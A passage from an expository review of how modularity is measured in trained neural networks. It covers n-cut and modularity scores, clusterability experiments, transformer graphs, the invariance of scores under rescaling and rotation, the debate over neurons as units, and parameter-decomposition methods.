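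The standard reply to Kleinberg is that his consistency axiom is too strong. If five clusters fall into two widely separated groups and the gap between the groups grows, someone might reasonably report two clusters rather than five. Ackerman and Ben-David instead put axioms on the measure of a partition's quality, where comparable requirements can all be met together. In 2009, Good and colleagues mentioned both results and considered it an open question whether such impossibility theorems carry over to networks.

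The theorem applies when the best-scoring partition is taken to be the graph's modules. It does not address the scores themselves, so it does not show that Q or the n-cut is a bad way to compare two partitions of the same graph.

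## What graph scores show in trained networks

Most of the evidence on whether trained networks have a low n-cut comes from Filan and colleagues. They trained image classifiers in dozens of configurations and compared them with untrained networks and with copies with shuffled weights. Earlier researchers had sorted neurons into modules but had not shown that trained networks were more modular than untrained or shuffled ones.

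### From weights to a graph

The simplest networks in the study are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. They have 784 inputs (one per pixel), four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and ten outputs (one per class). In the graph, each input, hidden neuron and output is a node, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight. Excitation and inhibition of equal strength therefore look the same. The graph also omits the biases.

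In convolutional networks (CNNs), the usual design for images, the units are channels. A small grid of weights links each pair of channels in adjacent layers, and the edge weight is the sum of the absolute values in that grid. A version based on squared weights gave similar results. The graph leaves out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end, so the score covers only part of the network.

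Filan and colleagues divided each graph into 12 groups by spectral clustering and computed the n-cut. They did the same for 50 copies of the network, each with the weights shuffled within each layer. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the trained network, so a consistent difference in n-cut must come from how training arranged them.

They also varied whether training used pruning, dropout, L1 regularization or L2 regularization. Pruning removed small weights until 90 percent of the weights were gone. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. L1 regularization penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, and L2 the sum of their squares.

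A predecessor of the study was titled *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). The 2021 paper uses the more cautious word "clusterable" and says only that its results give hope that networks are also modular in some sense. Scores from a follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), are not directly comparable with the study's because the follow-up's n-cut formula has an extra factor of one half.

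### Scores for image classifiers

Each row of the table shows averages over five networks. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories, and VGG is a family of deep CNNs. With 12 groups, the chance value of the n-cut is 11.

| Network and data | Training | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
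| MLP, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Dropout, pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | L2, pruning | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | L1, pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L2 | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | No regularization or pruning | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout, pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

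Pruned MLPs trained without L1 or L2 regularization are consistently, but only slightly, more clusterable than their shuffled copies. In the pruned MNIST networks, about 74 percent of a typical group's edge weight leads out of the group (the n-cut divided by 12), compared with 77 percent in the shuffled copies. With dropout, the figures are 70 and 77 percent. Random shuffling rarely produces a share as low as the trained network's.

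In six pretrained ImageNet models, which sort photographs into a thousand categories, statistical significance was a poor guide to the size of the effect. Each model had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. ResNet-34 scored 6.318, while its copies averaged 6.375 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so its score was 57 standard deviations below the average but less than 1 percent lower. ResNet-18 differed from its copies' average by 7 percent, but by only about two standard deviations. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six at 2.91, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. Its shuffled copies, which have the same architecture, averaged 2.94, so training contributed almost nothing to the low score.

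The reversals in the table are much larger than the positive results. MLPs trained with L1 regularization and pruning scored 10.06, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. A plausible explanation is that L1 regularization leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. Shuffling scatters the large weights, and some of them will link small, nearly isolated groups of neurons, each of which adds almost nothing to the n-cut. In the trained network, large weights have to form paths from input to output, because a neuron with strong inputs and no strong outputs is useless. If this is right, the shuffled copies score well because they are fragmented, and the comparison has little to do with modules.

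The reversal also depends on the task. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs to compute 512 polynomials of two variables, which share eight building blocks such as *x*²*y*. With L1 regularization and pruning, these networks scored 6.67, compared with 8.47 for their copies, and all five had a better (lower) score than every copy.

Fragments also affected the scores of trained networks. Filan and colleagues retrained the networks that had near-zero n-cuts, all of which were MLPs with L2 regularization. They describe no similar filter for the shuffled copies. If they replaced fragmented networks but kept fragmented copies, the L2 networks would look less clusterable relative to their copies than they should.

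### Two baselines and the number of clusters

The study's other baseline is untrained networks, and the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Untrained MLPs have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. MLPs trained on MNIST with L1 regularization and no pruning average 9.06, so training seems to have made them more clusterable. But shuffled copies of these trained networks average 6.50, so the networks seem less clusterable than the same weights in random order. Without regularization, trained networks average 10.02 and their shuffled copies 10.17. L1 regularization therefore raises absolute clusterability but lowers relative clusterability.

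Comparing against untrained networks is especially misleading for pruned networks. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on random images with random labels, and the networks learned nothing. Their average n-cut before pruning was 10.29, the same as for untrained networks, and pruning lowered it to 9.34. Shuffled copies of the pruned networks averaged 9.33, so the whole improvement came from having fewer connections.

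A stricter shuffle moves only the weights that survived pruning, which leaves the pattern of connections intact. Filan and colleagues found that the trained networks they tested this way still had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies. These copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, and much lower for networks trained with dropout. A pruned network's relative clusterability therefore comes partly from which connections remain and partly from how strong they are.

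The result also depends on the number of clusters. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters instead of 12, most pruned MLPs still beat all 320 of their shuffled copies. With two clusters, none of the 40 networks did, and the MNIST networks without dropout averaged 0.333, compared with 0.330 for their copies. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any number of clusters that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

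The layers probably explain the exception. Shuffling within layers does not change the total weight between one layer and the next, so a split between two layers has the same n-cut before and after. If the average weight were equally large in every layer, a split between the first and second hidden layers of these MLPs would have an n-cut of 0.34. The observed values range from 0.31 to 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks. With two clusters, the algorithm may therefore be separating early layers from late ones. A larger *k* forces it to divide neurons within layers, where trained and shuffled networks can differ.

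### Memorized noise, split images and mixed datasets

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusterability arises when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this by changing the data.

Their random-label experiments tested whether clusterability requires learning. MLPs given 60,000 random images could not learn the labels, even in 1,000 passes through the data, and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 random images, networks without dropout memorized every label. After pruning, their n-cut averaged 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffled copies, and all ten networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their copies. Networks with dropout averaged only 21 percent accuracy, and six of ten had a lower n-cut than every one of their copies.

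Clusterability therefore accompanies learning and is not produced automatically by the training algorithm. But this result also weakens the link between clusterability and functional parts, because a network can be relatively clusterable without having learned anything that a person would divide into parts. Random labels have no obvious subtasks, although different neurons could in principle memorize different images. Yet the gap between the memorizing networks and their copies was 0.41, compared with 0.30 for networks that had learned to read digits. The sizes of these gaps are not strictly comparable, because the memorizing networks trained for more passes through far fewer images.

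The "halves" experiments used tasks that do have parts. Each image consisted of two MNIST digits squeezed side by side. In the "same" version, both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. In the "diff" version, the digits were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A network could solve the "diff" task by reading each half separately and combining the results at the end, so the researchers expected this task to produce more clusterable networks.

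After pruning, the "diff" networks had an n-cut of 8.46 against 9.18 for their shuffled copies, and the "same" networks had 8.92 against 9.04. The larger gap for "diff" fits the prediction. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the gaps were much closer, at 0.41 for "diff" and 0.35 for "same", and the "same" networks had the lower n-cut. The reported scores don't show whether one cluster handled the left half and another the right. In a similar test on CNNs, which received the two images in separate input channels, none of the 20 pruned networks beat all of its shuffled copies.

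If clusters specialize in different kinds of input, a network trained on a mixture of two datasets should have a lower n-cut than a network trained on either one alone. Filan and colleagues tested this by mixing MNIST with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. Without dropout, the n-cut was 8.88 for digits alone, 7.36 for lines alone, and 7.96 or 8.26 for mixtures, depending on whether the two datasets shared class labels. Both mixtures had a higher n-cut than lines alone, so the experiment doesn't support this kind of specialization. The researchers warn, however, that the lines dataset is artificial and may not be representative.

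### Clusters chosen in advance

Changing a network's initial weights can also lower its n-cut. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron of an untrained MLP one of ten tags, then strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After ordinary training on MNIST and pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for networks with standard initial weights. Test accuracy was 98.3 percent, compared with 98.4 percent, so networks that perform about equally well on this task can have very different scores. The method lowered the n-cut much less in CNNs.

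In small MLPs trained with pruning, a penalty on the Laplacian's second, third and fourth eigenvalues reduced the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 percent.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, took this approach further with a simpler score. They assign the input neurons and output neurons of a layer to *k* clusters and compute

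*C* = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Suppose two clusters each contain two inputs and two outputs, every weight inside a cluster is 2, and every weight between clusters is 1. There are eight weights of each kind, so *C* = 32/(32 + 8) = 0.8. With absolute weights instead of squares, *C* would be 0.67. The researchers used squares to give large weights more influence.

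One study found that networks with ordinary training form "highly enmeshed" clusters. For a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, *C* was about 0.6 with two clusters. The study takes chance to be 1/*k* for *k* clusters, which is 0.5 for two. For Pythia-70m, a small open language model, *C* was 0.60 with two clusters, 0.24 with four and 0.12 with eight.

These numbers are weak evidence on their own. The chance value is 1/*k* only if the clusters have equal sizes. If both the inputs and the outputs split 72 to 28, a random division into two clusters gives 0.6 instead of 0.5. The scores for four and eight clusters are slightly below 1/*k*, so the search missed the best division. *C* averages exactly 1/*k* over all equal divisions, so at least one of them must score that high. As printed, the algorithm clusters the inputs and outputs separately and has no step that pairs the two sets of clusters. With an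 arbitrary pairing, even a perfectly modular layer could score near zero.

The overall results are still consistent with what Filan and colleagues found. Their pruned MNIST networks can be called clusterable if the baseline is shuffled copies, which cluster slightly worse, or enmeshed if the baseline is full separation, since the networks' groups are far from separate.

To make networks more modular, Golechha and colleagues add a reward for high *C* to the training objective. They first started from clusters found by their algorithm, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they switched to arbitrary clusters made of equal-sized blocks of consecutive neurons. The resulting networks scored very high on *C* itself. After two passes of fine-tuning, Pythia-70m had a *C* of 0.98 with two clusters and 0.95 with eight. A small transformer learned to add numbers that wrap around, as on a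 clock, with perfect accuracy and a *C* of 1 in every component.

Here the analyst chose the boundaries, and training adjusted the weights to fit them. The high scores show that networks can be trained to fit an arbitrary partition, but not where an ordinary network's own boundaries are, if it has any.

It is less clear whether the imposed clusters take on separate jobs, because two versions of the paper disagree. The earlier version reported that they do. In a CIFAR-10 network, for example, one cluster was enough on its own to recognize deer, and the network could not recognize deer without it. A later version found no more task specialization in clustered models than in ordinary ones. This comparison is needed because blocks of neurons in an ordinary network may also contribute unequally to different classes. If the later finding holds, weights can separate almost completely without the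 functions separating too. One possible reason is that *C* covers one weight matrix at a time, so other parts of the network can still mix what the clusters compute. Training with imposed clusters did seem to simplify the circuits for individual classes. These circuits had on average 61 percent more parameters in CIFAR-10 networks that were not trained this way.

### Graphs of transformers

Each attention head in a transformer adds its output to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and later components take their input from it. Because no single weight connects one head to another, researchers must decide how to compute the edges before they can build a graph of heads.

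Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computes them from the weights. A component's write matrix *W* determines which directions of the stream it writes to, and another component's read matrix *R* determines which directions that component reads. The coupling coefficient is

‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two single neurons, this is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. If one writes along (1, 0) and the other reads along (0.6, 0.8), the coefficient is 0.6. Under random rotations, the average squared coefficient is exactly 1 divided by the number of dimensions. The small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 768 dimensions, so a typical chance value is about 0.036.

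Across seven models, between 70 and 89 percent of head pairs were coupled much more strongly or much more weakly than expected by chance. In GPT-2 small, Wang found five communities of heads with a Q of 0.283, below the 0.3 or 0.4 usually taken as a sign of modules. Yet one community contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which let it copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Ablating that community destroyed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy from context. Ablating any group containing all five heads might have had a similar effect, so it is more telling that the clustering put them together without information about what they do.

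Wang's graph shows which channels the weights permit, whether or not the model uses them. Other researchers build graphs from activity. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, studied about 15 to 20 neurons in a language model's final layer that have an outsized influence on the prediction of rare words. Each edge was the correlation between two neurons' activations, and Liu left out correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. In GPT-2 XL, two groups of such neurons had Q values of 0.11 and 0.07, while random groups of the same size averaged 0.09. Pythia-410M gave a similar result. Liu concludes that these neurons are distributed and do not form modules.

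The measurement does not quite support that conclusion. Liu seems to have computed Q on graphs that contained only the influential neurons. Q then measures whether these neurons divide into subgroups, not whether they stand apart from the rest of the layer. If they all formed one tight module, Q would be close to zero because there would be no subgroups to separate. A low Q is therefore compatible with both hypotheses Liu set out to compare.

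Activity graphs also require more choices than weight graphs. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) correlates 4,096 units over 1,000 samples and keeps each unit's 20 strongest correlations. This rule produces at least 40,960 edges even if no two units are related. The search for communities also has a resolution setting, which the paper fixes at 0.001. The search can return a different partition each time, so *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) runs it 100 times, counts how often each pair of nodes lands in the same community, and clusters those counts. This makes the partition more stable, but it can still depend on how the researchers built the graph.

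*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026) uses a third kind of edge. It estimates which neurons contribute to a language model's prediction on each prompt and links those that repeatedly do so together. It searches for communities at several resolutions, then tests them by ablation on new prompts. The search only proposes candidates, so an arbitrary choice of resolution matters less than it would if the score were the final result.

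### Tasks with known parts

Nobody knows the correct partition of GPT-2, so it is hard to tell whether a score is right. Some researchers therefore study networks after designing either the network's structure or the structure of its task.

In *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance*, Arya and Lee (2026) built networks with a fixed number of equal communities and a fixed share of connections between them. In these networks, Q is approximately 1 minus the share of connections between communities, minus 1 divided by the number of communities. If 10 percent of connections are between communities, Q is 0.40 with two communities and about 0.78 with eight, although the communities are equally separate in both. Arya and Lee, like Good and colleagues, therefore warn against comparing Q across networks with different numbers of communities. In Arya and Lee's experiments,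 densely connected communities improved image classification in networks of moderate depth but worsened it in networks with eight layers.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, designed a task that a network could solve with four separate channels. The network receives four numbers and must return four, each a different nonlinear function of just one input. To test whether trained networks use separate channels, the researchers link neurons in a layer that have similar incoming weights and examine the eigenvalues of the resulting graph's Laplacian. Four clean modules should give four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1. The largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues indicates the number of clusters, so the analyst does not have to choose it.

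No four-part structure appeared with ordinary training, with L2 regularization, or with random noise of constant size added to the activations. When the noise grew with a neuron's activation, four modules emerged clearly. A penalty that multiplies each neuron's squared activation by its squared outgoing weights had the same effect without any noise. The score also followed changes in the task. When two of the inputs had to be mixed before the functions were applied, the first layer had three modules and the later layers had four.

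Qian and colleagues explain the difference by whether each method penalizes mixing. An L2 penalty is the same whether a layer mixes the four inputs or keeps them separate, so it doesn't push the network to separate them. Noise that grows with activation can penalize mixing. Dropout is noise of this kind, because switching off a neuron causes a larger error when its activation is larger. It also produced modules in their networks, which may be why it made the MLPs of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. However, the amount of data needed for modules to emerge grew exponentially with the number of separate functions, so it is doubtful that the same mechanism would produce many modules in a large network.

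The networks without modules had learned the task. Qian and colleagues point out that a network can mix the four inputs in its early layers and separate them later, and that there are far more solutions of this kind than modular ones. In such a network, each output depends on only one input, but the neurons in between do not form four groups. Four separate channels might still exist as directions in activation space, but a graph whose nodes are neurons cannot show them.

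## Networks that compute the same function with different weights

A score for a network's structure should stay the same when the weights change in a way that leaves the network's computation unchanged. The n-cut and Q fail this test when computed from raw weights.

### Rescaling a neuron

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two outputs and no biases. The first input, first hidden neuron and first output form one group, and the second of each form the other. Every weight within a group is 1 and every weight between the groups is 0.2. The edges between the groups then weigh 0.8 in total and each group has a volume of 4.8, so

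n-cut = 0.8/4.8 + 0.8/4.8 = 0.33

Now multiply the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. This leaves the function unchanged, but the edges between the groups now weigh 2 + 0.02 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.42, and the volumes are 22.62 and 6.42. For the same partition,

n-cut = 2.42/22.62 + 2.42/6.42 = 0.48

The Q of this partition falls from 0.33 to 0.18. The best partition also changes. In the original network, no split into two has a lower n-cut than the two groups. In the rescaled network, the lowest n-cut is 0.41, for a split that puts both inputs with the first hidden neuron and both outputs with the second. Someone who treated the best partition as the network's modules would report different modules for the same computation.

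Rescaling can bring the n-cut of a network with two hidden layers arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and two outputs, and every weight between adjacent layers is 1. Splitting it between the hidden layers gives an n-cut of 0.67. Scaling the first hidden layer's activations up by 10 and the second's down by 10 changes the weights between the hidden layers to 0.01 and all the others to 10, which reduces the n-cut to 0.001.

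Comparing the network with shuffled copies gives some protection, because in this last example the copies also score 0.001. But rescaling a single neuron changes the mix of large and small weights in a layer, so the n-cut of the shuffled copies may not change by the same amount as the network's own.

### Fixing the scale

Filan and colleagues noticed this problem when they trained networks with a penalty for poor clusterability. Cutting weights close to zero adds little to the penalty, so training could reduce it by rescaling neurons without making the network more modular. After each training step, they therefore rescaled every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias had a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of √2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. They chose √2 because it suits a standard way of initializing ReLU networks. In the first example above,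 this procedure turns the original and the rescaled network into the same network, with an n-cut of 0.33.

They describe this step only for training with the penalty. They made a related correction for convolutional networks that use batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's activations and then multiplies them by a learned factor. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights by 10 therefore has no effect on later layers. Filan and colleagues divided the weights by the channel's standard deviation and multiplied them by the learned factor before building the graph, so this rescaling does not change the graph either.

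Fixing a norm makes the score invariant to rescaling, but the score then depends on how the norm is fixed. Suppose the second hidden neuron in the first example has outgoing weights ten times as large, so the network computes a different function. The n-cut of the two groups is 0.45 if every hidden neuron has an incoming norm of √2, 0.50 if the incoming norm is 1, and 0.41 if each neuron's incoming norm equals its outgoing norm.

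One reason to prefer equal incoming and outgoing norms is that, of all the rescalings of a neuron, this one has the smallest L2 penalty (if the penalty leaves out the bias). Training with L2 regularization therefore pushes networks towards it. Networks trained in the same way may end up on similar scales, so comparing their raw scores is less risky than comparing the scores of networks trained with different kinds of regularization.

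### Rotating a linear layer

Rescaling changes the size of a neuron's weights but leaves its connections in place. A change of basis can create or remove connections.

Suppose the two hidden units are linear, so they pass on their sums unchanged. The first input connects only to the first hidden unit, which connects only to the first output. The second input, hidden unit and output are connected in the same way. All four weights are 1. The network then consists of two separate paths and has an n-cut of 0.

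Let *a* and *b* be the hidden activations, and replace them with

*a*′ = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *b*′ = (*b* − *a*)/√2

This rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees. The next layer can undo the rotation, because *a* = (*a*′ − *b*′)/√2 and *b* = (*a*′ + *b*′)/√2, so the network still computes the same function. However, all eight possible connections now exist, each with an absolute weight of 0.71. The n-cut of the original groups is 1, the chance value for two groups. The second eigenvalue of the graph's normalized Laplacian is also 1, so no other split has a lower n-cut.

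The first input still has no influence on the second output, because the two routes between them contribute +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The graph doesn't show this cancellation because it contains only absolute values.

Several parts of a transformer are linear in this way. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, the residual stream starts with a token's embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word or word fragment), and attention heads and MLP blocks add to it. Inside a head, queries and keys determine how strongly it draws on each position, and values carry the information. The table lists ways to change the weights without changing the function.

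| Part of the transformer | Permitted rewriting |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Rotate it, and adjust all weights that read from it or write to it |
| Values in a head | Mix them in any reversible way, and unmix them in the head's output weights |
| Queries and keys in a head | Mix the queries and compensate in the keys; some ways of encoding position restrict this |
| ReLU neurons | Reorder them; multiply an activation by a positive number |
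| GELU neurons (a smooth relative of ReLU, used in GPT-2) | Reorder them |
| Gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one through a curve | Reorder them; multiply an activation by any number except zero |

Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block uses it. Rotations preserve length, so rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match still leaves the network's function unchanged, provided the normalization's fixed factors have been merged into the neighbouring weights. Stretching the stream in one direction generally changes the function, even if the weights are adjusted in the same way.

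This distinction matters for Wang's coupling coefficient between attention heads, which compares the directions one head writes to with those another reads. Rotating the stream leaves the coefficient unchanged, so it passes the test that a graph of individual stream coordinates would fail. But in the earlier example with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), stretching the second coordinate by a factor of 10 changes the reading direction to (0.6, 0.08) and raises the coefficient from 0.6 to 0.99. In a transformer without normalization, that stretch would also leave the network's function unchanged.

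### Are neurons the right units?

Defenders of neuron graphs can reply that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs changes the result. If two ReLU neurons receive the sums 1 and −1, their activations are 1 and 0. Rotating the sums clockwise by 45 degrees first turns them into 0 and −1.41, so both activations are 0, and no later rotation can recover the lost 1. The neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks are therefore part of how the model computes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe each such neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream.

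This reply establishes that neurons are special coordinates, but a single neuron can still have several unrelated functions. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network but not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

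The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. For example, a layer with two dimensions can pass on five features by giving them directions 72 degrees apart. When one feature has a value of 1, reading along the two neighbouring directions gives 0.31, and reading along the other two gives −0.81. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 turns all four false readings into zero. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. Two units cannot be divided into five groups, so no partition of them could separate the five features.

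In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread their own evidence. Cammarata had helped discover the best-known circuit for superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out, but on a second look nothing read that combination.

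Cammarata attributes the muddle in the late layers of the image model InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, counted separately) have one main job, and about 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. Many apparent mixtures developed from a single older job. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

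Two studies in November intervened on models as well as describing them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert blocks of a larger Qwen model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. They found that most neurons have a single computational role or one that far outweighs the rest, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined neurons' effects on the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in a Llama model looks polysemantic because it is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

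*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. Keeping the rise in loss at 2.9 percent required 37.9 percent of the neurons per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5 percent in the largest. The share falls with model size, but a person tracing a computation has to deal with the number of neurons, which rises about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest.

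These findings make MLP neurons a more defensible choice of node than they seemed in 2023, but they do not settle whether the neurons form modules. Even if each neuron represents a single concept, the graph can be densely connected and a neuron can serve many purposes. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes to both computing and religion but would have to go into one module or the other. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, even if most of them represent related concepts. None of these findings establishes a preferred set of coordinates for the residual stream or the inside of an attention head.

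### The Local Interaction Basis

Some researchers have tried to compute the right units from the network instead of defending neurons as the units. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) look for directions in each layer that affect the next layer and interact with as few of its directions as possible. Their method, LIB, has four steps.

1. Record a layer's activations on many inputs and subtract the average. Find the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Drop the directions with almost no variation and rescale the others to have equal variance.
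2. Work backwards from the output. For each recorded input, compute the Jacobian, a table of how much a small change along each direction would change each feature in the next layer. Stack these tables and apply a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by their total effect. Rotate the activations to line up with them, drop the directions with almost no effect, and multiply each of the rest by the size of its effect.
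3. Measure the link between each pair of features in adjacent layers with integrated gradients. This method averages the effect of a feature while the layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values, and multiplies the average by the feature's activation. Square the results, average them over the data and take the square root.
4. Take the logarithm of each link, relative to the weakest link that the network needs to stay accurate, and search for the partition with the highest Q.

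The output layer gets only the centring and rotation of step 1. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to know how many nodes must be removed to disconnect two modules, but finding that number takes too much computation, so Q serves as a proxy.

Suppose we apply the first two steps to the rotated linear network, with independent inputs of equal variance and the first output doubled. Step 1 cannot undo the rotation because the variance is equal in every direction. Step 2 recovers the two separate paths because a change along the first has twice the effect of a change along the second. If the paths were equally strong, the method would have no basis for choosing one direction over another.

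Apart from such ties and borderline decisions about which directions to drop, the resulting features do not depend on the basis used for the hidden layers, because step 1 removes any stretching or skewing and step 2 removes any remaining rotation. A Q computed from the LIB graph therefore passes the invariance test, unlike a Q computed from raw weights.

LIB finds more structure in some networks than in others. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks usually convert the numbers into waves of a few frequencies, so the right modules would separate the frequencies. LIB removed more irrelevant directions than principal components alone, leaving 3 in the middle layer across the five networks instead of about 14. It gave sparser interactions across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP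 in only three. In one network the modules mostly separated the frequencies, but the researchers had picked that network for its simplicity and adjusted the search's resolution setting. They concluded that their search for modules was not reliable.

LIB did better on small MLPs that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Its interactions were sparser than those between principal components in every layer of all five networks. In one network, keeping only 25 links between each pair of layers changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. LIB also identified a single direction in each layer that distinguishes animals from vehicles. Setting the value along that direction to its average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, which is good evidence that the direction has this function.

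The method largely failed on GPT-2 small and a much smaller language model. The first four directions in GPT-2 small tracked a token's position in the text, but the others were hard to interpret. Principal components did about as well. Researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of the interactions in either basis without raising the loss by more than 0.1, which they considered a fairly large increase. They found no evidence of modularity in the language models' graphs.

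That negative result depends on the method, because LIB allows at most as many features as a layer has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this restriction is wrong for language models and explains the failure. LIB users don't have to choose neurons as units or pick a norm for their weights, but they do have to choose the layers, the data, the cutoffs for dropping directions and a formula for the links. The limit on features also rules out superposition from the start.

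### Decomposing the parameters

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) drop that restriction in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list, the parameter vector, and split it into several lists of the same length that add up to the original. Each list is a component, a candidate for one of the network's mechanisms. A component can involve many neurons in several layers, and several components can use the same neuron.

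A list of numbers can be split in endless ways, so they need a criterion. They use minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data is the shortest. On a given input, the description includes only the components that the network needs, and each counts for more if it is complicated. Their measure of complexity is rank, the number of independent directions that a weight matrix reads from. In principle, they want to minimize

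Σ (over the active components) of the ranks of their weight matrices

In the example of five features in two dimensions, the weight matrix has two rows, one per hidden dimension, and five columns, one per feature. As a single component it has rank 2, so every input uses a total rank of 2. Splitting it by rows, which is equivalent to describing it neuron by neuron, gives two components of rank 1, but most inputs use both, so the total is usually still 2. Splitting it by columns gives five components of rank 1, and an input with one active feature uses only one of them, for a total of 1.

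If every input had three active features, dividing the matrix into columns would give a description length of 3, and the undivided matrix would be the shortest description. The same weights can therefore have five parts on one dataset and one part on another. This is reasonable if a mechanism is something a network uses on some inputs and not on others, but it means the result depends on the data as well as the network.

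Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) splits a network's parameters into components, which it trains with three penalties. The first penalizes any difference between the sum of the components and the original parameters. The second penalizes any change in the network's output when it runs with only the components that matter most on a given input, as estimated from gradients. The third penalizes complex components. Matrix rank could measure complexity, but it changes in whole steps, which makes it hard to reduce by training, so APD uses a sum of powers of the matrices' singular values instead.

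That substitution makes the penalty used in training sensitive to rescaling, unlike the ideal criterion, because singular values depend on the basis and rank does not. Suppose a component consists of one incoming and one outgoing weight of a ReLU neuron, both equal to 1. With an exponent of 0.5, its complexity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Rescaling the neuron by 10 changes the weights to 10 and 0.1 and raises the penalty to 3.48.

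Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The first represented five features in two dimensions. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns of the weight matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11 percent too short. A singular value decomposition could have found at most two components. The second network used 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions, one for each input, and APD found a component for each function. Ablating half the components barely changed the output if the relevant one remained, although some components also computed part of a second function. The third network had its 50 neurons spread over two layers. APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions than in the second network.

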